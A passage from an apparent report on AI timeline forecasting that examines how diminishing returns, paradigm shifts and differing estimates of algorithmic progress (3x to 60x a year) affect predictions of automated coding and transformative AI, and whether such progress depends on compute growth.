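An earlier model, which some of the same forecasters built for the scenario *AI 2027*, shows how much the treatment of diminishing returns can matter. With median values, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicts one in December 2031, almost five years later. About two of those years come from a smaller effect of automation before the superhuman coder arrives. The earlier model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would also improve twice as fast permanently. Under a rule like Davidson's, the boost to software progress fades. Another year comes from counting experiment compute as an input, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from revised parameters.

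Diminishing returns also affect progress after AI takes over the research. With the new model's median values, if better taste were the only source of improvement, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. The results therefore leave it uncertain whether automated research would keep accelerating or slow down without more compute.

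In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He moved his own median to mid-2032 because the model might contain mistakes and because training data could run short. The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Kokotajlo's settings gave a median of about 2029, which he kept, although he thought very early and very late dates deserved more probability. Full automation of coding is an earlier milestone than transformative AI. AI Futures Project also reports that the older models predict AI with broadly human abilities in 2040 with Davidson's original settings and in 2034 with *GATE*'s median parameters.

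METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the AI Futures model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, which suggests that much of this detail makes little difference. In METR's simpler model, only two parameters have a large effect on the forecast date: how quickly returns to software research diminish, and how quickly AI takes over tasks as effective compute grows. METR considered the measurement of algorithmic progress one of two key uncertainties. It expected software to become between a thousand and a hundred million times more efficient by 2035, or about 2x to 8x a year over nine years.

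### Changes of paradigm

All of these models represent better algorithms as a multiplier on compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought a multiplier was the wrong way to represent them. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a paradigm change that no efficiency factor could capture. By analogy, nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900, but many people could by 1920, and it would make little sense to describe that change as a saving in engine power.

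Yudkowsky put the same point as a challenge, quoted in *Bio Anchors*, to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute but only the technology of 2006. AlphaGo reached that level about ten years later. At Cotra's halving times, ten years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7 to 32, so 8 to 16 times the compute should roughly make up for the older methods. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers, and the extra compute would almost certainly not have been enough. In terms of the crossing condition, R was infinite for the methods of 2006, or so large that a factor of 16 made no difference.

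In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions that Cotra didn't make about how transformative AI would be developed. Cotra had also allowed for the possibility that 2020 methods would never be enough, and had named breakthroughs as a separate kind of progress. This is a fair defence of her report, but it doesn't show that a halving time can represent a breakthrough. Davidson explicitly assumes in his framework that developers build the final system by improving and scaling up current approaches, without needing to discover a new one.

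Events since then provide a better reply to Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten wrote in early 2026 that no change of the kind he described had occurred, and that scaling laws had mostly held. The closest case was test-time compute, which lets a model work on a problem for longer before it answers. Developers adopted it around 2024, when time horizons began to grow faster. *GATE* can represent this change as a multiplier. One or two orders of magnitude of extra compute at run time replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, up to a limit of a few orders of magnitude. A forecasting model that counts only training compute misses this gain, but the gain can be measured.

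The reply still holds in October 2026. The leading systems are still large neural networks, which developers improve by scaling them up and refining their training. This shows only that AI could get this far without a new paradigm. Kokotajlo thought that fixing two remaining weaknesses might take more than scale: current systems learn poorly from experience after training, and they need far more data than people do. He was unsure whether either had to be fixed before AI could automate its own research.

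A change smaller than a new paradigm can also move a forecast by years. With Kokotajlo's settings, full automation of coding arrives in 2034 if time horizons grow at a constant exponential rate. If they double roughly every four months, as they have more recently, it arrives in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, the acceleration in 2024 was probably too small to show up on Cotra's scale of many orders of magnitude. But its effect is large relative to the range of dates people now debate.

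Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find something better and would probably succeed. Transformative AI should therefore arrive sooner than Cotra's median, either because current methods work quickly or because something replaces them. A model with only a steady A leaves out the second possibility, so its late dates are probably too late.

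Forecasters could add a yearly chance of a breakthrough to their models. Kokotajlo raised the idea of modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. Even a 5% chance each year gives a 64% chance of at least one breakthrough over twenty years. But nobody has a good way to estimate the yearly chance, or how much compute an undiscovered method would need.

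## How fast algorithmic progress has been, and how it is measured

A forecaster who includes algorithmic progress needs an estimate of how fast A grows. Nearly all published estimates come from records of existing models' release dates, training compute, and test scores. Researchers either look for models that reach the same capability with less and less compute, or fit an equation that relates capability to compute and date. Epoch AI's essay on software progress calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

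### Matching an old result with less compute

The graph method has four steps.

1. Choose a level of capability, such as a score on a benchmark.
2. Find the first model that reached this level and note its training compute.
3. Among later models, keep each one that reached the level with less compute than any model before it.
4. Plot the compute of these record-setting models against their release dates, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line.

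The slope of the line is the rate of progress. If the line falls by half an order of magnitude a year, A grows about 3.2x a year.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train networks to AlexNet's accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 popular open-source networks so they could measure compute rather than estimate it. They found that the compute required fell 44-fold over seven years, halving every 16 months. Newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and fewer FLOP per image, though how much each contributed to the savings varied from network to network.

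The estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the performance level chosen. If the level is easy, an early model can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If it is hard, an early model might need an enormous amount of compute, or might never reach it, so algorithms seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

Aaron Scher applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in the post that MIRI published. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He repeated the steps for scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on. Some of his results were:

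| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17x |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1x |

The median over all levels was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted was 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

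Each line rests on a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the first model on the line for a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but algorithms had not improved by an order of magnitude in that week. The line for a score of 10 has only three record-setters, and leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 1.15x to about 10 million x a year. The median is much steadier. When a critic suggested that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x.

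*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks its main method with a similar analysis, which gives estimates of algorithmic progress from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The estimate is 300x for models with capability scores between 1.3 and 1.6, but 10x for those between 1.4 and 1.7. Such a small shift in the range should hardly matter, so most of the difference is probably noise.

Scher also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, did better on tests, and used about a tenth of the training compute. That is roughly a 40x reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, which may offset part of the saving in training.

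Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress. A company that is catching up knows that the capability is possible and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Forecasting transformative AI requires knowing how much algorithmic improvements help the leading company. This is harder to measure because it involves estimating what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it.

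### Fitting an equation

A researcher who uses an equation doesn't have to choose one level of capability. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this method in effect averages over many levels. But the method needs a lot of data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right. Erdil and Besiroglu used it on image classifiers in 2022 and estimated progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5x. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses this estimate as its baseline.

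Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues did the same for language models in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out their equation. With some letters changed to avoid clashes, it is

loss = E + u / (p × P)^α + v / (d × D)^β.

The loss is the model's error in predicting text, P is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large P and D became, and u, v, α and β are constants. p and d describe how efficiently a given year's methods use parameters and data, and each is assumed to grow exponentially at a constant rate. Fitting the equation means finding the constants and growth rates that best reproduce the losses of real models.

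Suppose, for illustration, that parameter efficiency, p, grows 1.5x a year and data efficiency, d, grows 2x. A year later, a developer can reach the same loss with two-thirds of the parameters and half the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the compute needed falls by a factor of three. Ho and his colleagues' central estimate was also 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x on updated data. Most of the gain seemed to come from using data better, but small changes in the fitting procedure could shift the estimated gain from data to parameters, while the total stayed more stable.

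*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also co-wrote, replaces loss with a broader measure of capability. It first uses 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to place all the models on one scale. This step doesn't use compute or dates. The equation is then

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where the logarithm is natural, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data.

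Larger training runs usually came with better methods, so fitting one line through all the models would attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Ho and his colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

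The estimate is very sensitive to k. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 implies progress of 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 implies 20x. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the improvement, so algorithms must explain more. Across the three model families, the confidence intervals run from barely above 1x to 50x, though Ho later gave the range as 2x to 50x. When he and his colleagues estimated k from all the models at once, accepting the bias, they got only 2.7x. A regression that includes the date as well as compute gave 20x.

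Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizons instead of a capability scale. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.45. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year. With fixed algorithms, compute would have had to grow about 14x a year to produce this. It grew roughly 4x a year, and they attribute the remaining factor of about 3.5x to algorithmic progress, with an interval from about 2x to 37x.

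This estimate includes post-training, the further training that follows the large initial run, and measures something closer to useful work than loss does. But it depends on only two families, and some of the time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores.

### The range of current estimates

The table lists the estimates for language models. The last column mixes statistical intervals with personal judgements, so its entries are not fully comparable.

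| Source | Basis | Yearly factor | Range or interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability, with k from model families | 6x | 2x to 50x across families |
| The same | Models matched by capability | 10x | 2x to 400x across levels |
| The same | Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
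| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5x | 2x to 37x (95%) |
| MIRI | Matched models, 2023 to 2025 | 16x median, 20x overall guess | 2x to 200x (80%, for the guess) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's own guess in 2026, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Ho doubts it is a coincidence that different approaches all allow for such fast progress. This is reasonable, but the estimates are less independent than they look. Ho worked on the estimates in five of the table's seven rows, and the other two use training compute figures from Epoch AI's database. An error in that database could affect most of the table.

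Scher and the critic who called his method unreliable also disagree less than the intervals suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, scored 65.9 on Scher's index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 20 times less training compute. The critic predicted about 13 times less, but warned that this target would overstate true catch-up progress.

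Forecasters were still using these numbers in 2026. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use 3x a year as a conservative rate of algorithmic progress and cite 6x as a higher one. They multiply the 3x by 1.5x for cheaper hardware and 2.5x for growing investment, then round the result, about 11x, down to 10x. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

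### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b came out five years later and scores higher on MMLU. One can convert that improvement into a rate by fitting a line to MMLU scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's other non-reasoning GPT models. The line gives an estimate of how much compute those models would need to match gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI divides that estimate by the compute gpt-oss-20b used and, averaging over the five years, finds algorithmic progress of 2x to 5x a year.

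Over five years, 2x a year compounds to 32x and 5x a year to about 3,000x. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so reaching gpt-oss-20b's score on the older line would take between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

The comparison could overestimate or underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. The later GPT models had better algorithms than GPT-3, so the line through them is too steep and makes compute look more useful than it was, which lowers the estimated rate. But gpt-oss-20b works through a problem before it answers, which GPT-3 did not, and it may have been trained on the outputs of a larger model. Both raise the estimate.

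### Better data, distillation and post-training

At 10x a year, methods would have become nearly a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of it came from better data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they process their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay experts to write more. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

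Byrnes tries to separate these sources in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His test case is nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this split:

- 6x from cheaper hardware
- 5x from better learning algorithms
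- 2.5x from making better use of the chips
- 8x from better data

He hasn't checked the split in detail, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of algorithmic progress. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP needed. Together they reduce it 40x, or 1.7x a year, while the learning algorithms alone account for less than 1.3x a year. Counting the whole fall in cost as algorithmic progress would give 2.5x a year.

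Better use of chips is especially easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, and the connections between them slow the chips to 40%. Its engineers then bring the figure back up to 60%. That makes training 1.5 times faster, but a forecaster whose C assumes 60% has already counted that gain. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year includes some double counting of this kind.

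Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), learning algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the rest of Ho's original 3x to improvements that save more compute in larger runs.

A forecaster can reasonably include better data in A, since it lowers the compute needed. But better data may improve fewer skills than a better learning algorithm would. Data that experts write to teach programming will help a model to program, but may do little for other skills that transformative AI needs.

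Distillation is a harder case because the published training compute usually covers only the smaller model, not the run that produced its teacher, so the saving looks like pure efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes identifiable distilled models from its main estimate. Including them lowers the estimate from 6x to 5x, so distillation doesn't seem to explain the fast rate there. However, companies often don't disclose distillation, and some of the remaining models probably learned from other models too.

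Scher thinks excluding distilled models is unprincipled, because developers will normally have existing models to learn from. Including them makes sense for measuring catch-up progress, but makes less sense for predicting when somebody first reaches a capability.

Most of the estimates capture post-training poorly. Ho's 2024 study covers only pre-training. The later ones include some of the gains from post-training, but companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Earlier work that Ho collects suggests that individual post-training techniques often improve performance as much as 5x to 30x more training compute would, and that early reasoning models were about 10x more efficient on difficult science and mathematics questions. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year for post-training, without explaining how it arrived at it. Multiplying that by 3x for pre-training would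 give 9x, which is close to Ho's guess but only weak evidence for it.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Scher takes each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so recent models seem to need less training compute for a given score partly because of this extra compute. He considers this a minor problem, because running a model costs fairly little compared with the budgets of many people who might misuse it.

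Falling prices give a rough check on estimates of algorithmic progress. Scher cites work finding that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has dropped 5x to 10x a year, and that removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware leaves about 3x a year for algorithms. He takes this as a small reason to expect algorithmic progress to be slower than 20x to 60x a year. But these prices are for running models rather than training them, and Byrnes attributes most of the fall to distillation.

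### Errors in compute and capability

Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many leading models. Errors in these estimates particularly affect the graph method because it keeps the model with the lowest figure. A model whose compute is overestimated usually gets ignored, but one whose compute is underestimated can set the record. As more models come out, a large underestimate becomes more likely, so the record can fall even if algorithms don't improve. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200x a year, mainly because of a couple of wrong entries in the database.

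Missing models can also distort the line. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but there was no good estimate of its compute. Including o1 could have lowered the start of the line and made the slope gentler.

Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which makes later models look more capable than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading company has published its own scores with benchmarks on which none has. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring because a company may tune its models to a benchmark without publishing a score.

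Scher's index is also biased towards recent models. It includes tasks that require using tools, and hardly anyone trained models for such tasks two years earlier. An old model may therefore score badly partly because its developers did not train it to use tools.

### Differences between laboratories

Ho's 2024 equation gives every laboratory the same p and d in a given year, but some laboratories have better algorithms than others. Whitfill points out that this difference matters if laboratories consider the quality of their algorithms when deciding how much data or compute to use.

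If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the equation will attribute their models' unusually good performance to data. It will then overestimate the benefit of data and underestimate algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if a laboratory with better algorithms needs only a modest training run to lead, while its rivals use more data to keep up. Large runs will then have mediocre results, so the equation will underestimate the benefit of data and overestimate algorithmic progress.

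Whitfill used the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's study to simulate how a correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size affects the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. He set the true rate at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, meaning better algorithms went with more data, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ.

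Some evidence suggests that the rate of progress estimated in Ho's study is too high. The study found that the exponent β, which describes how quickly the loss falls with more data, is about 0.04, but experiments that held algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. The study calculates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss, at a fixed amount of data, by β, so the rate would be about nine times too high if β is about nine times too small.

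The factor of nine divides the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If it applied to all of Ho's 3x, progress would fall to the ninth root of 3, or about 1.13x a year, and the halving time would lengthen from less than eight months to more than five years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and his colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Ho nevertheless describes the criticism as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

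The regression in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* may have the same problem. Its estimate of 20x a year implies a k of about 0.12, whereas the average within model families is 0.168. Compute has a smaller effect in the regression than when the training recipe stays the same, as one would expect if some laboratories use large runs to make up for weaker algorithms. The families vary so much that the difference could also be due to chance. Estimating k within a family avoids the problem in that step, but comparing b across laboratories can reintroduce some of it.

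A rate of 1.13x a year would compound to less than 2x over five years, while the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b suggests at least 32x, so 1.13x is probably too low for A as a whole. Pre-training alone could have improved much more slowly, because some of that 32x comes from post-training and better data aimed at the kinds of questions in MMLU. Whitfill recommends experiments that deliberately vary compute or algorithms, since more records of the same kind won't remove the bias.

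### Choosing a rate for a forecast

A forecaster can be fairly confident that A grows well above 1x a year, but not about how far above. Ho's 80% interval is 2x to 50x a year, which corresponds to halving times of twelve months to about two months. He adds that his answer might change from one day to the next.

A forecast of when the first transformative system will arrive should give more weight to the lower half of this interval than a forecast of how quickly others will catch up. Most estimates above 10x come from matching models after the fact, a method that gives higher estimates when models are distilled and is sensitive to outliers. A rate based only on pre-training, such as Ho's original 3x, could still be too low because it leaves out techniques that have since become important.

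The rate of algorithmic progress also has to match the forecaster's definition of C. If C counts all training compute and not only the initial run, it already includes growth in post-training compute, so A should include only the gains that this growth doesn't explain.

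## Whether algorithmic progress can be separated from growth in compute

The crossing condition multiplies C(t) by an A(t) that depends only on the year, which assumes that methods would have improved just as fast if training runs had stayed small. This is doubtful because some improvements save a larger factor of compute in larger runs, and because researchers need compute to find improvements at all. In both cases, part of the growth in A comes from growth in C, so a forecaster who expects budgets to level off shouldn't assume that A will keep growing at the same rate.

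### Improvements that save more in larger runs

Ho's study of language models implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models with old and new methods on the same web text and compared how much compute each method needed to reach the same loss.

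Their modern model was a Transformer with today's standard components. They compared it with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language models before the Transformer, and with a "Retro Transformer" that had earlier versions of four components. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, about a millionth of GPT-3's training compute.

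The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. At an easy target for the loss, which the Transformer reached with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a harder target, which took the Transformer about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version had 6.3x and 26x.)

Later changes to the Transformer mattered much less. Most saved less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the components' separate savings predicts a gain of 21.7x over the LSTM, but together they gave only 7.9x. The Retro Transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one, so its disadvantage barely changed with scale.

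### Two lines with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues fitted the part of the loss that training can remove to K × C^(−α), where K is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With both axes logarithmic, these are straight lines, and the Transformer's is steeper. A Transformer trained with C FLOP therefore matches an LSTM whose compute is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Dividing by C gives the gain over the LSTM:

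A ∝ C^0.39.

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this gain by about 2.4.

Suppose that everyone switches to the Transformer in 2017 and nobody has another idea afterwards. If training runs grow 4.1x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, then A measured against the LSTM grows by 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7x a year, even though methods haven't changed since 2017. If runs grow only 1.5x a year, A grows about 1.2x a year, and if runs stop growing, so does A. Measured against the 2017 Transformer, A stays at 1 throughout.

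The yearly rate thus depends on the reference method, and a forecast has to use the method R assumes as its reference. Cotra's neural-network anchors assume the machine learning of 2020, when the leading language models were already Transformers, so her R includes Transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs. A forecaster who lowers R at a rate measured from 2012 to 2023 counts some of that advantage twice.

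### How much of past progress this explains

A correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data also became more valuable with scale. A recipe published in 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper found that both should grow by about the same factor. A formula from Gundlach and colleagues puts the compute saving at about 1.2x for a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18x at 10^24.

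The formula assumes that developers had followed the older recipe, which is unclear for many models. For a training run of GPT-3's size, the recipe gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a compute saving of about 11x for a model that followed the recipe, but the same scaling law gives only about 3x for GPT-3 as it was built.

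Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which their trend for notable models reaches in 2023. The total gain over an LSTM is 3,360x:

- 352x from the switch to Transformers, with the older recipe for size and data
- 3.7x from correcting the recipe
- about 2.6x from everything else, including 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token

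The switch and the correction make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total works out to 2.1x a year over the eleven years, compared with about 2.5x a year for Ho's figure of 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues left out gains from better tokenizers (1.68x) and better data (up to 3x) because the published estimates were too uncertain. Including both at full value would close most of the gap.

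The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slopes has a large effect. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.75x to 2.6x a year. The switch and the correction still account for most of the gain in every variant.

A larger concern is that the LSTMs may not have been trained as well as they could have been. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM's line might be steeper and the Transformer's advantage might grow more slowly.

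The result also covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it doesn't show that compute explains most of the recent progress. gpt-oss-20b's advantage over GPT-3 is at least 32x at equal training compute, and the corrected recipe explains perhaps 3x of that. The rest has to come from better data, post-training and other changes.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that Ho's regression should in principle separate compute from the date, because his records after 2018 include models of many sizes. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the regression should show no progress. The commenter conceded that compute and date are so closely correlated in these records that the result is very noisy.

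### Byrnes's decomposition

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes sorts the improvements by kind. He allows about 10x for changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018: roughly 3x for mixture-of-experts models, 1.5x for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for changes they didn't test. A member of that team replied that many of the untested changes came after the period their paper covers.

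Byrnes also lists changes that make long inputs practical. The original Transformer needed so much memory for long inputs that chips would have been idle most of the time. He thinks these changes are probably very important, but doesn't know how to express them as a saving in compute.

Of the kinds of algorithmic progress, making a given setup run faster is the most closely tied to growth in compute. Byrnes guesses that this work might make a careless first version 20 times faster, but the gain is limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its peak speed and no number can take up less than one bit. As companies buy more and faster chips, engineers have to redo much of this work to keep the chips busy. A commenter supports this with figures showing that training used 46% of the chips' peak speed for PaLM in 2022 and 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

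New chips can make it hard to separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute. Suppose a chip does arithmetic faster with less precise numbers, and engineers adapt the training method so that the model loses little quality. If the cost of training then falls by a factor of 1.3, the company may call this algorithmic progress, while an outsider will see a chip that performs more FLOP per dollar. A forecaster who takes the company's estimate of algorithmic progress and the outsider's estimate of compute growth will count the same gain twice.

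Byrnes also has a category for better data and a last one for changes he doesn't consider efficiency, such as training models to reason at length. A commenter objected that these changes can be measured as efficiency too, because a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. The commenter is right for a forecast built on a threshold.

### What scale dependence implies for forecasts

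Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much methods would have improved if compute had stopped growing. It uses the first version of the Gundlach paper, which put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400x. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain falls to 155x, and the doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to 13.

Thirteen months is still too short for a forecast that starts today, because nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch to Transformers, which can't happen again. On the same figures, improvements that don't depend on scale add up to only about 2.5x over the eight years, or 12% a year, which is close to the 1.13x a year that Whitfill's correction implies for pre-training. The two arguments have different weaknesses, so their agreement is modest evidence that pre-training progress at a fixed scale is slow.

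The 12% may include gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, but Forethought cites one paper that estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10^20. The two papers disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it increases with compute. Other gains shrink as compute grows. Filtering the training data helps small runs, but one paper claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

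Post-training matters more for current systems, but there is less evidence about it. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model learns from its successful attempts, so it has to succeed some of the time before it can improve. Small models also seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought thinks it's rather likely that such techniques work better at scale, but nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

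If much of past progress depended on growing compute, this suggests that A will grow more slowly once compute stops growing. Forethought points out that past progress also becomes a less reliable guide to future progress. Each increase in scale may make some improvements useful that were worthless in smaller runs, and nobody knows how many more there are at scales developers haven't reached. This widens the range for A in both directions, but it seems a weak reason to raise the central estimate.

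The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit AI. One draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would steadily weaken the cap. If most of that decline depends on larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer. The plan *AI 2040* would instead let runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought doubts that this would work, because improvements that grow with scale become easy to notice in larger runs. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100.

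### Research that needs compute

Compute can also affect A through research. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, and more chips allow more and larger tests. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on this link, using an equation for research that has the same form as *GATE*'s but takes only the compute used for experiments as input. If that compute grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/φ times as fast, where λ and φ are the exponents in *GATE*'s equation. They argue that A reaches this growth rate within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been, so they ignore the transition.

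They then assume that METR's time horizon is a power of effective compute, (C × A)^γ, and that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute. This gives

(growth rate of the time horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × (growth rate of compute).

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. The forecaster doesn't need to know γ, λ or φ, because the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth since 2018 already includes their effects.

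Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as the press reported them in 2025, and assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute keeps growing at about its old pace until around 2028, and its growth then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

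The dates assume that time horizons double every seven months while compute stays on its old trend. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so the dates are probably too late. The delay still illustrates what happens when algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

The proportional rule depends on several assumptions:

- *Researchers don't matter.* When Whitfill and colleagues add staff to the equation, with a weight of about two-thirds, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6x a year, much more slowly than its compute.
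- *Returns to compute don't diminish.* The time horizons of the largest Llama and Qwen models level off slightly. If that pattern is real, the slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.
- *AI doesn't take over the research.* With compute as the only input, no amount of AI labour can speed up A. The model therefore excludes by assumption the feedback that Davidson and AI Futures Project try to estimate.

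The evidence for the central claim is also indirect. The good fit within the Llama and Qwen families concerns the effect of compute when algorithms stay the same, so it doesn't show whether experiments drive A. If A had grown with time rather than with experiments since 2018, compute, algorithms and time horizons would all have followed the same exponential curves. Only a sharp slowdown or speedup in compute growth could distinguish the two explanations.

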